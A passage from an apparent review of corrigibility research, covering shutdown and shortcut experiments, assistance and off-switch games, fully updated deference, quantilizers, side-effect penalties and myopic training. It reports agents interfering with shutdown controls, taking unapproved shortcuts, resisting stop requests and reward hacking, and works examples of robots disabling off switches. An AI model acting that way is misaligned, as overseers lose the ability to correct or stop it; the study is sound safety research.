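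### Forbidden shortcuts when the permitted route fails

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (May 2026) measured a wider range of instrumental behaviour. They gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to finish its analyses before its virtual machine shut down, and could either ask for an extension or interfere with the shutdown controls. In another, an agent could cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval.

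Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. About two thirds of these cases came from two Gemini models, and 85% came from three of the seven tasks. The total includes task versions whose rules allowed the shortcut, so not every case broke a rule.

The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points over the matching baseline, when the researchers blocked the official procedure so that the agent could finish only by taking a forbidden shortcut. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. These results fit the idea that agents interfere with controls when the task requires it, and give little support to the idea of a general drive for survival or resources. However, as in AISI's impossible cybersecurity task, a blocked procedure may bring out behaviour that is rare in everyday work.

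### Evidence of settled goals

An agent with a settled objective can be expected to keep resisting even after it knows that a request is genuine. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, 60.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the controller had verified the request, compared with 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. These responses made up less than 1% of all tests in each setting. Unclear authority cannot explain them, although a few may be mistakes with the controls. In most other tests, a plain message was enough to override the task, so the task was not a settled objective for these models.

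The agents' responses to different wordings of the request also suggest that they were protecting the task rather than their own operation. In the main tests, non-compliance was lowest in all three settings when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. It was higher when the message told the agent to stop but left the task in place. The convergence argument predicts this pattern for an agent whose goal is to finish the task, because cancellation removes its reason to continue. If the agents had been protecting their own operation, cancellation should have made little difference.

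These experiments provide little evidence about goals a model might have acquired in training. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt, which a later message can replace more easily than a goal encoded in the weights. They also measured only what a model does once a request arrives. An agent that had persuaded its operators never to send one would have scored as fully compliant, so the tests could not detect the behaviour that Clark's argument predicts.

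## Keeping the agent uncertain about its objective

Since an agent with a settled objective gains little by letting people correct it, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues propose agents that don't know their objective at the start. Such an agent tries to bring about what people want and treats human behaviour as its main evidence of what that is. If an engineer reaches for the off switch, the agent learns that its current plan is probably bad.

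### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this proposal a mathematical form that researchers now call an *assistance game*. The game has two players, a human and a robot (which can be any artificial agent). Both receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter $\theta$ representing the human's preferences. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible value of $\theta$, and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

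A robot can share its owner's reward without sharing the owner's tastes. If it sees its owner make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for the owner, not to get coffee for itself. Its general aim of serving the human never changes, but what that aim requires depends on what the human does while the robot is running.

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function by watching them and assuming that they act as efficiently as possible. In an assistance game, the person can often do better by teaching the machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person who can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, before a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to this person and a staple 0.48. Without a robot, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If they did the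 same with a robot that had considered all preferences equally likely, it would infer that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's.

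### The written reward as evidence

People also write objectives down, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as one more piece of evidence about what they want. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that will cross lawns and dirt paths. She wants it to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive straight through lava.

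Inverse reward design assumes that Alice is likely to write a given reward if it would produce good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid \xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the written reward, which puts a weight on each feature, such as grass or lava, and $w^*$ is the intended reward. $\tilde M$ is the training environment, $\phi(\xi)$ measures how much of each feature a path $\xi$ contains, and $\pi$ gives the paths a robot would take there under the written reward. A higher $\beta$ means the robot assumes Alice is better at designing rewards.

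The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each intended reward is, given the one Alice wrote. Her training environment had no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava would have produced the same paths there as one that ignores it. The robot therefore stays unsure about lava, though it can be fairly confident about grass. Similarly, if the utility company wrote its outage count for a grid agent that could not change the safety thresholds, the count is no evidence that the company wants them loosened.

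Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot assigns equal probability to crossing lava being worth +10 or −10, the average is zero, and a robot that maximizes the average will take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the method with risk-averse planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities, and in their simulations the robot went around the lava. But a risk-averse robot would also avoid a harmless paved road if Alice had not thought of roads either.

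### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether an uncertain robot would leave its off switch enabled. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows what the plan is worth, while the robot has only probabilities for its value.

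Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. Suppose also that the human makes the wrong decision at rate $e$, whether the plan is good or bad. The robot's three options then have these expected values:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ |
| Switch off | $0$ |
| Wait for the human | $0.6(1-e)\times10-0.4e\times10=6-10e$ |

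If the human never errs, waiting is worth 6, because the human allows every good plan and stops every bad one. Waiting remains the best option up to an error rate of 0.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. This is an instance of a general result in decision theory that free information cannot make a decision worse on average. The robot has a reason to wait only if the human's decision carries information about the plan, so a switch that went off at random would give it none.

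Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the plan is good. Acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth $9.9-10e$, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours its plan defers only to a human who is less likely to be wrong than it is. Even a human who never errs would now add only 0.1, so the robot would not ask if asking reduced its payoff by more than that. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) reports that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the game's main results require human feedback to be free.

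The agent therefore defers less as it becomes more confident, and an agent that is certain will defer only to a human it believes never errs. This is a problem because the agent is supposed to become more confident as it learns what people want. Higher stakes slow the effect. If a bad plan would do 100 units of harm instead of 10, a robot that is 99% sure should still wait for a human who errs up to about 9% of the time.

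### Real and apparent human error

Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the child should not have a big red off switch. Their model of human error assumes that people seldom make a wrong decision when much is at stake, but the most important decisions about a power grid may also be the hardest to understand.

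*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for any pattern of overseer errors, including different error rates for good and bad plans. (One term in the main theorem has the wrong rate, but the last line of the proof has the right one.) The difference matters when the overseer is cautious. Suppose an overseer catches every bad plan but also stops 2% of the good ones. If a robot is 99% sure that a plan is good, and the plan is worth 10 if good and −10 if bad, then waiting for the overseer is worth about 9.7 and acting is worth 9.8, so the robot would bypass the overseer. A company that prefers the overseer's caution must make sure the robot weighs the harm of a bad plan much more heavily than the benefit of a good one.

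Milli and colleagues showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders. Clark cites this as a limit on how far uncertainty supports obedience. A grid agent that refused a mistaken order would help the company, but it would also be deciding which orders were mistaken.

A person's choices can also look like errors when they are not. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider people who cannot rank two options because each is better in a different way and they cannot weigh one advantage against the other. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually make such people choose between two answers, and someone forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other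 tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this person will appear irrational to an agent that assumes people can always rank their options.

Suppose the person in the off-switch calculation cannot rank the options in a fifth of the questions and answers those at random. Whatever ranking the agent settles on, about half of the random answers will contradict it, so about 10% of all the person's choices will look like mistakes. If the agent applies that error rate to every decision, it will stop deferring to the person once it is more than 90% sure of its plan.

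Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an agent must be able to represent incomplete preferences as well as uncertainty. They also prove that if people have limited rationality, an agent stays under their supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want, rather than giving only its single best prediction of their preferences. Letting people answer "I can't choose" would be a fairly easy change to how developers collect preferences, but it would not help with real mistakes.

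### When the agent and the human know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the plan. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption. In one of their examples, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. Another agent supplies code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

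| | Legacy code, for version 1.0 | Modern code, for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for permission, the person doesn't know which code it has. A person with version 1.0 should refuse, because +3 and −5 average out to a loss, and a person with version 2.0 should agree, which gives an average payoff of 1. The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The person can then infer from a request that the code is modern, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. So even when the person is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same objective, the best policy may be for the assistant to sometimes act without asking.

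Giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. Consider a variation on the example, not taken from the paper, in which the person doesn't know the version either. They should then approve everything, for an average payoff of 1/2. That is the best the pair can do, so the assistant loses nothing by always asking. If the person then learns that the computer runs 1.0, refusing is right for modern code but wrong for legacy code, and the person can't tell which one the assistant has. The assistant therefore stops asking about legacy code. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the agent less information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, can also reduce deference.

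The problem goes away if the assistant tells the person which code it has. The person can then make every decision correctly, the average payoff is 2, and the assistant can always wait. Garber and colleagues show that this holds generally when the AI can pass on everything it has observed. Passing on everything is easy with two kinds of code, but much harder for a grid agent that has read a year of logs and whose operators have only a few minutes to decide.

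*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the agent knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for a shutdown unnecessarily. This guarantee applies where people need it least, because an agent that knew this much would learn little from being switched off.

### The prior is also fixed in advance

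An assistance-game agent can update its estimate of what people want, but only by rules its designers chose beforehand, including the prior and the assumptions about how preferences produce behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small mistake in those rules can remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands.

In Carey's example, the human's preference $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth $2-52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has mistyped the minus sign as a plus. This robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it learns about $\theta$. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no other case is worth more than 2, the expected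 value is negative whatever the human does.

Adding a shutdown button does not help if the robot can choose to ignore it. Under the faulty formula, carrying on is best for either value of $\theta$, so the robot treats an order to stop as a human mistake. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that takes the risky one. This is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid situations where the button works if it can.

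Even if a bug can defeat almost any safety measure, Carey argues that verifying one small shutdown module is more realistic than verifying a whole prior and all the approximations a practical system would need. This seems right, since an off switch exists for cases where something else has already gone wrong. An off switch that works only if the agent's model of human preferences is correct gives little protection against errors in that model.

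*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the broader objection that an assistance-game agent, though uncertain which utility function the human has, assumes that the human has one. If human values do not fit that form, more evidence will only make the agent surer of something false. Benavoli and colleagues weaken this assumption by allowing incomplete preferences, but they do not remove it.

### Fully updated deference

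Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty gives an agent only a temporary reason to accept correction. The argument, known as the problem of *fully updated deference*, runs as follows:

1. The agent defers because people know something about its objective that it does not.
2. It can learn this by observing, questioning and studying people, without leaving them able to switch it off.
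3. Once it has learned all it can, no evidence can settle its remaining doubts, so it acts on the average of the possibilities. It then behaves like an agent with a settled objective.
4. An agent that foresees this already has a reason to avoid being shut down, so that it can finish learning and act on the result.

The off-switch game can illustrate the second step. With the plan that has a 0.6 chance of being good and a human who errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 5. Suppose the robot can instead disable the switch, study the human's preferences, and then judge the plan itself with a 5% error rate. That is worth 5.5, so the robot disables the switch. Clark notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out this possibility themselves.

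*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but isn't quite sure which colour that is. The AI would have good reason to ask people about the colour, but none to stop if they objected to the paperclips.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that this AI simply has a bad prior. If the prior assigns some probability to what people really want, and the AI reasons well, it will learn what they want given enough evidence. Switching it off would then be a mistake by those people's own standards. Fully updated deference is therefore dangerous mainly when the prior is wrong. But people deciding whether to switch an AI off still cannot tell whether it is well informed or has become confident in a wrong answer.

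A more practical reply is that human preferences are complicated enough to keep an agent uncertain for a long time, and that people could improve the prior in the meantime. This is plausible for an agent that learns slowly and asks often, but less plausible for one that can read most of what people have written about their values before it first acts.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to oversee it. The off-switch game is a special case of this model. The agent's incentive to ask comes from learned rewards rather than from uncertainty about its objective, so it need not disappear as the agent comes to know people better. However, deference then becomes another learned goal, which may fail in conditions unlike those in training.

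### Revising the objective after deployment

People can also change the objective as they see its effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show mathematically how optimizing an incomplete proxy can ruin what the proxy leaves out, and they extend their model to allow such changes. At regular intervals, the human looks at the state of the world and gives the machine a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the machine off.

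The human should reward the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this the *sensitivity* of an attribute:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

The numerator is how much utility a small increase in attribute $s_i$ adds, and the denominator is how much of the limited resources it uses. In the content recommender example, the sensitivity is $1/(2s_i)$. At the starting point $(1,1,7,7)$, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so rewarding revenue and engagement is right at first. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum, so the designers should stop the optimization there. If they don't notice until the system has reached $(7,7,1,1)$, they can bring it back by rewarding diversity and well-being.

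Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions guarantee improvement until the most sensitive attributes become equal, one more of them than the proxy can include. The guarantee has three conditions:

- The machine must be efficient, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only to gain something for the proxy. A machine that might destroy any amount of well-being for a tiny gain is safe only if the human switches it off immediately.
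- It must change the world slowly compared with the time between revisions.
- It must not hinder the revisions.

The last condition is part of corrigibility, so revision cannot make an incorrigible agent corrigible. At each revision, the designers must also judge how much each attribute matters, including the well-being they left out of the proxy. They need to notice when well-being is getting low, but they don't need a formula for it.

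Marklund and colleagues suggest a more continuous form of revision, in which an agent learns human preferences while it operates. The designer can give feedback on the agent's actions, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn from the environment what the designer wants. This could greatly reduce the information designers must supply beforehand, because an agent that asked only about outcomes within its reach would not need most of the theorem's long list of safe outcomes. They have not proved that this works, and they leave open when continual updating prevents a catastrophe. It cannot help if the agent causes one before anyone has answered its question.

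### Assistance games in practice

For years, researchers could solve only toy assistance games, because the machine must plan under uncertainty while predicting how a person will respond. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made exact solutions exponentially faster to compute and removed the need to assume a rational human. Most of these games still had about ten possible goals or fewer.

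In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the plan tries to help. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and reduced its reward. The AssistanceZero algorithm uses a neural network to predict the person's goal and next actions, and a search procedure to plan from those predictions.

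The researchers tested the assistant with a simulated person, modelled partly on recordings of five people playing. The simulated person needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with the assistant, which built about a quarter of the house. Real participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. Developers begin training chatbots in roughly the same way, by having them imitate people. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and a person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

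Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped a little with the standard algorithm. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. In a proper assistance game, both players get credit for every correct block, so the assistant has no incentive to do this.

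Two papers from July 2026 extend the theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to both learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated interactions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives exact solutions for problems where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step.

All this makes assistance games a much more realistic way to train helpful assistants, but it is little evidence that they keep a powerful agent correctable. The Minecraft assistant had no off switch to disable, and the worst it could do was put blocks in the wrong place. Its training and test houses came from the same collection, so its prior was approximately right, which is the assumption Carey and Yudkowsky dispute.

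Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how developers might train language models this way. The assistant would talk with a simulated user whose task it does not know at first, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would benefit from asking questions and would have less reason to deceive the user, because the user's approval would no longer determine the reward. For coding, they suggest using hidden tests as the goal, so that the assistant has a reason to look for bugs the user has missed. But those tests would themselves be a written objective, open to the kind of cheating that METR found.

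## Limiting how hard the objective is pursued

A flawed objective can be useful for a while before it does damage. The content recommender that pursued only revenue and engagement made its designers better off until its proxy reached 10, with losses after that. If people could make a machine stop increasing its proxy at roughly that point, they might not need an objective that includes everything they want. But they would have to find the point and stop the machine there without losing most of what it could do for them.

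### Staying close to a trusted baseline

When developers train language models with rewards, they often penalize a model for moving far from the pretrained version they started with. Marklund and colleagues analyse an idealized form of this practice. Their agent chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{proxy reward}]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_0)$$

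Here $P_0$ is a baseline distribution that people trust. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $P$ equals the baseline and grows as $P$ puts more weight on policies that are rare under it. The number $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. At zero, the agent simply follows the baseline. The solution is

$$P(\pi)=\frac{P_0(\pi)\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'}P_0(\pi')\,e^{\lambda \hat f(\pi')}}$$

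where $\hat f(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of policy $\pi$. Each extra unit of proxy reward multiplies a policy's weight by $e^\lambda$.

Suppose a grid agent has three possible policies (the figures are not from the paper). Leaving the grid alone has a proxy reward and a true value of 0. Repairing faults has a proxy reward and a true value of 1. Loosening the safety thresholds has a proxy reward of 2 but a true value of −100. The baseline is what the company's staff do now, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 respectively. At a pressure of 1, the three weights are 0.9, about 0.272 and about 0.0007, and dividing each by their sum gives the new probabilities.

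| Pressure | Leave alone | Repair | Loosen | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 23.2% | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 44.9% | 0.33% | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 82.7% | 12.3% | 1.07 | −11.5 |

The true value peaks at about 0.18, when the pressure is around 1.4, and drops below the baseline's when the pressure is around 2.1. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a company that watched only the proxy reward would have no warning of the decline.

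A little pressure helps if policies with a higher proxy reward also tend to have a higher true value under the baseline. The initial gain in true value per unit of pressure is the covariance of the two, about 0.07 here. A bad baseline can make this covariance negative. If the staff loosened thresholds 1% of the time and repaired faults 9% of the time, the baseline would be worth −0.91 and any pressure would lower the true value.

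Marklund and colleagues prove a general result about moderate pressure, called Goldilocks' Law. They compare an agent with a baseline that picks at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment. The theorem requires some chance that these policies differ in true value. Then, however little information a proxy may contain about what people want, the agent can beat the baseline on average with some proxy within that limit and some positive level of pressure. An unrestricted maximizer might need far more information just to avoid a catastrophe.

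The proof uses a proxy made by scaling down the true reward and adding random noise. The noise cancels out on average and a trace of the true reward remains, so a little optimization pressure helps. But errors in a real score are seldom random. The outage count, for example, is wrong precisely where an agent can gain most from the error. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the right amount of pressure for a particular proxy, and the gain may be tiny.

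### Quantilizers

The Kullback–Leibler penalty only weakly discourages rare policies. At a pressure of 5, it lets the grid agent loosen thresholds more than 1,200 times as often as the staff do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a stricter limit, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A *quantilizer* ranks actions by proxy reward and keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a share $q$ of the baseline's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their baseline probabilities. With $q=1$ it imitates the baseline, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches a maximizer.

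A quantilizer $Q$ never takes an action more than $1/q$ times as often as the baseline does. For any harm $c(a)\ge 0$ that an action may cause, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{P_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[c].$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the baseline's expected harm. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or what kind of harm to expect. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee scores higher on the proxy.

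In the grid example, repairing faults and loosening thresholds together make up exactly the top tenth of the baseline. A 0.1-quantilizer repairs faults 99.9% of the time and loosens thresholds 0.1% of the time, for a true value of about 0.9. At a pressure of 4.5, the agent with the Kullback–Leibler penalty gets almost the same proxy reward but a true value of −6.7. The example favors the quantilizer, because nearly everything in the top tenth happens to be good. With $q=0.01$, the quantilizer loosens thresholds 1% of the time and its true value falls to −0.01.

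*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The chosen apple is probably safe even though nobody has inspected any of them. Quantilizing therefore requires a trusted baseline, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where that should come from. Human behaviour is a natural choice for work that people already do, but it is less useful for new tasks. The designers must also choose $q$. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) poses the open question of when an agent could set such a threshold itself.

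Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee is useful. Carey splits the true reward into a part that designers wrote down and a part they omitted. The guarantee needs an upper limit on the omitted part, and the higher that limit, the weaker the guarantee. Suppose that, on the omitted part, half of the baseline's actions do 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm, so the baseline averages zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher on the proxy, a 0.5-quantilizer takes only harmful actions and does 100 units of harm every time. This is just twice the baseline's expected harm, as the bound allows, but the quantilizer does none of the baseline's good.

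Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel forward without falling but earned proxy reward for leaning forward. In all three tasks, agents that fully optimized the proxy exploited it and got less true reward than quantilizers that learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. But agents that imitated all the demonstrations did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A trained network only approximates a quantilizer, so its results can fall short of the theory.

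Quantilizing also protects less well against harm that builds up over many decisions. Suppose staff independently loosen each of six thresholds 1% of the time, and only loosening all six is dangerous. Staff would loosen all six once in a trillion times. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately with $q=0.1$, and loosening scores higher on the proxy, it loosens each threshold 10% of the time and all six once in a million. This makes the dangerous combination a million times as likely, although no single decision broke the tenfold limit. Quantilizing over complete plans instead would restore the limit, but the selection would then be spread over all six decisions and could improve each one only slightly.

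The cap also applies to good actions. If a person would think of some brilliant repair once in a million attempts, a 0.1-quantilizer will use it at most once in 100,000. MIRI sees an advantage in how rarely a quantilizer does anything unusual. An agent designed only to do well enough might build a maximizer, since that would be an effective way to meet its target. A quantilizer would rarely build one, or seize resources, if its baseline hardly ever does.

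### Penalties for side effects

Instead of comparing an agent with a person, designers can compare each of its actions with doing nothing. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, developed a method of this kind called *attainable utility preservation*. They reasoned that an action with large effects, such as breaking expensive equipment, makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the ones that designers forgot. Their agent therefore has some auxiliary goals and pays for any change in its ability to achieve them:

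$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return the agent could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The penalty has weight $\lambda$, so a higher value makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the agent could get 10 on each of two auxiliary goals by doing nothing, and an action would change these to 6 and 12. The changes of 4 and 2 add up to 6, which is 0.3 of the original total of 20. If $\lambda$ is 0.67, the penalty is about 0.2, which reduces the value of an action from 1 to 0.8.

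The agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. If it hides from engineers who want to shut it down, it keeps the ability to pursue its goals. This counts as a gain because the agent would have lost that ability by doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent had to avoid side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. They chose the auxiliary goals at random, and as few as five were enough. This result is encouraging because random goals contain no information about what the designers forgot.

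The simplest version of the method failed a test in which the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. The method compared disabling the switch immediately with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable it. On an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the first option was worth 250 and the second 249, so the penalty was only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250. An agent can make that comparison by predicting what would happen if it did nothing for several steps, but this requires a good model of its environment.

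The weight of the penalty was also critical. With a weight above 1 the agent never reached its goal, and with a low weight it caused side effects. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the weight until the agent does something useful. This is sensible if useful behaviour appears before harmful behaviour as the weight falls. It also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is not true for a grid agent during a power surge. And since the agent weighs the penalty against its reward, a large enough reward can still justify a harmful action, which could not happen under a rule that no reward can outweigh.

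*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a test of a more direct penalty. Language-model agents could do each other favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team, and the researchers penalized favours that harmed that team. Among the favours set as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents who asked for help fell by the same amount. Automatic feedback about errors that earlier changes had caused was more promising, because it seemed to help agents keep doing favours while choosing safer ways to do them.

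### Setting the penalty by trial and error

If nobody knows the right penalty in advance, an agent could adjust it as it works. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with a group of overseers, which may be smaller models or simple rules. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences between these scores. After each action, the method updates the penalty's weight:

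$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm the action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the average harm people will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=1$, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.95 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one fully harmful action. In the long run the average harm stays at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the agent does no more harm than $\alpha$ when it is cautious enough.

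Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record unethical behavior. Their method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward, and violation rates came close to the targets they set.

This is an improvement where mistakes are small and easy to see, because people can choose an acceptable error rate and let the method find the right level of caution. But the method finds that level partly by making mistakes, so the company must notice each harmful action soon after it happens. That is hard when a loosened threshold may cause no trouble for months. The guarantee also covers only averages, so it doesn't rule out a catastrophic blackout as the first serious mistake.

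### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the agent learns to exploit its score. This requires no trusted baseline or auxiliary goals. But the score keeps rising even when the agent is exploiting it, so developers need a separate measure of true value to decide when to stop, such as a hidden evaluation or a careful review of some of the agent's work. If they repeatedly choose the version that does best on that measure, they start optimizing for it too.

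A separate measure may also miss rare disasters. At a pressure of 2, the grid agent loosens thresholds in 0.33% of runs. If the company reviewed 100 runs, it would have a 72% chance of seeing no loosening. If it saw none, the runs would look about five times as good as the baseline, and the company would have reason to increase the pressure even though 2 is already above the best level.

Stopping early also prevents the agent from learning any useful skills it would have picked up later. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar objection to every method that simply optimizes less. Such methods restrict harmless planning and execution as well as harmful, so DeepMind's researchers do not expect the benefits to justify the restrictions.

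They are more positive about shortening the agent's planning horizon. In *myopic* training, developers ignore any outcome that comes after a set time. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. If its reward for the tests depends on whether the program later passes, it may learn to write tests that any program would pass. With myopic training, an overseer rates the tests when the agent writes them, and the program's later success does not affect that rating. In a 2025 study that DeepMind's researchers cite, Farquhar and colleagues combined myopic training with this kind of overseer approval to avoid multi-step reward hacking, including in a test-writing example.

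Myopic training lets an agent optimize as hard as it can within each step, so it reduces performance less than a general limit on optimization would. But the overseer must judge in advance whether a step is good. The agent will not learn a long-term strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer, and it may still learn to cheat within a single step.

### A limit in principle

Maier and colleagues base their case for limiting optimization on recent mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about what happens when people select more and more strictly for a high proxy score. The result depends on whether extreme scores come mostly from real quality or from errors in the proxy. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 reaches the top score by being excellent, and one in a million by exploiting a flaw. Selecting for the top score will then nearly always find an excellent candidate. If the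 two frequencies are swapped, it will nearly always find one that exploits the flaw.

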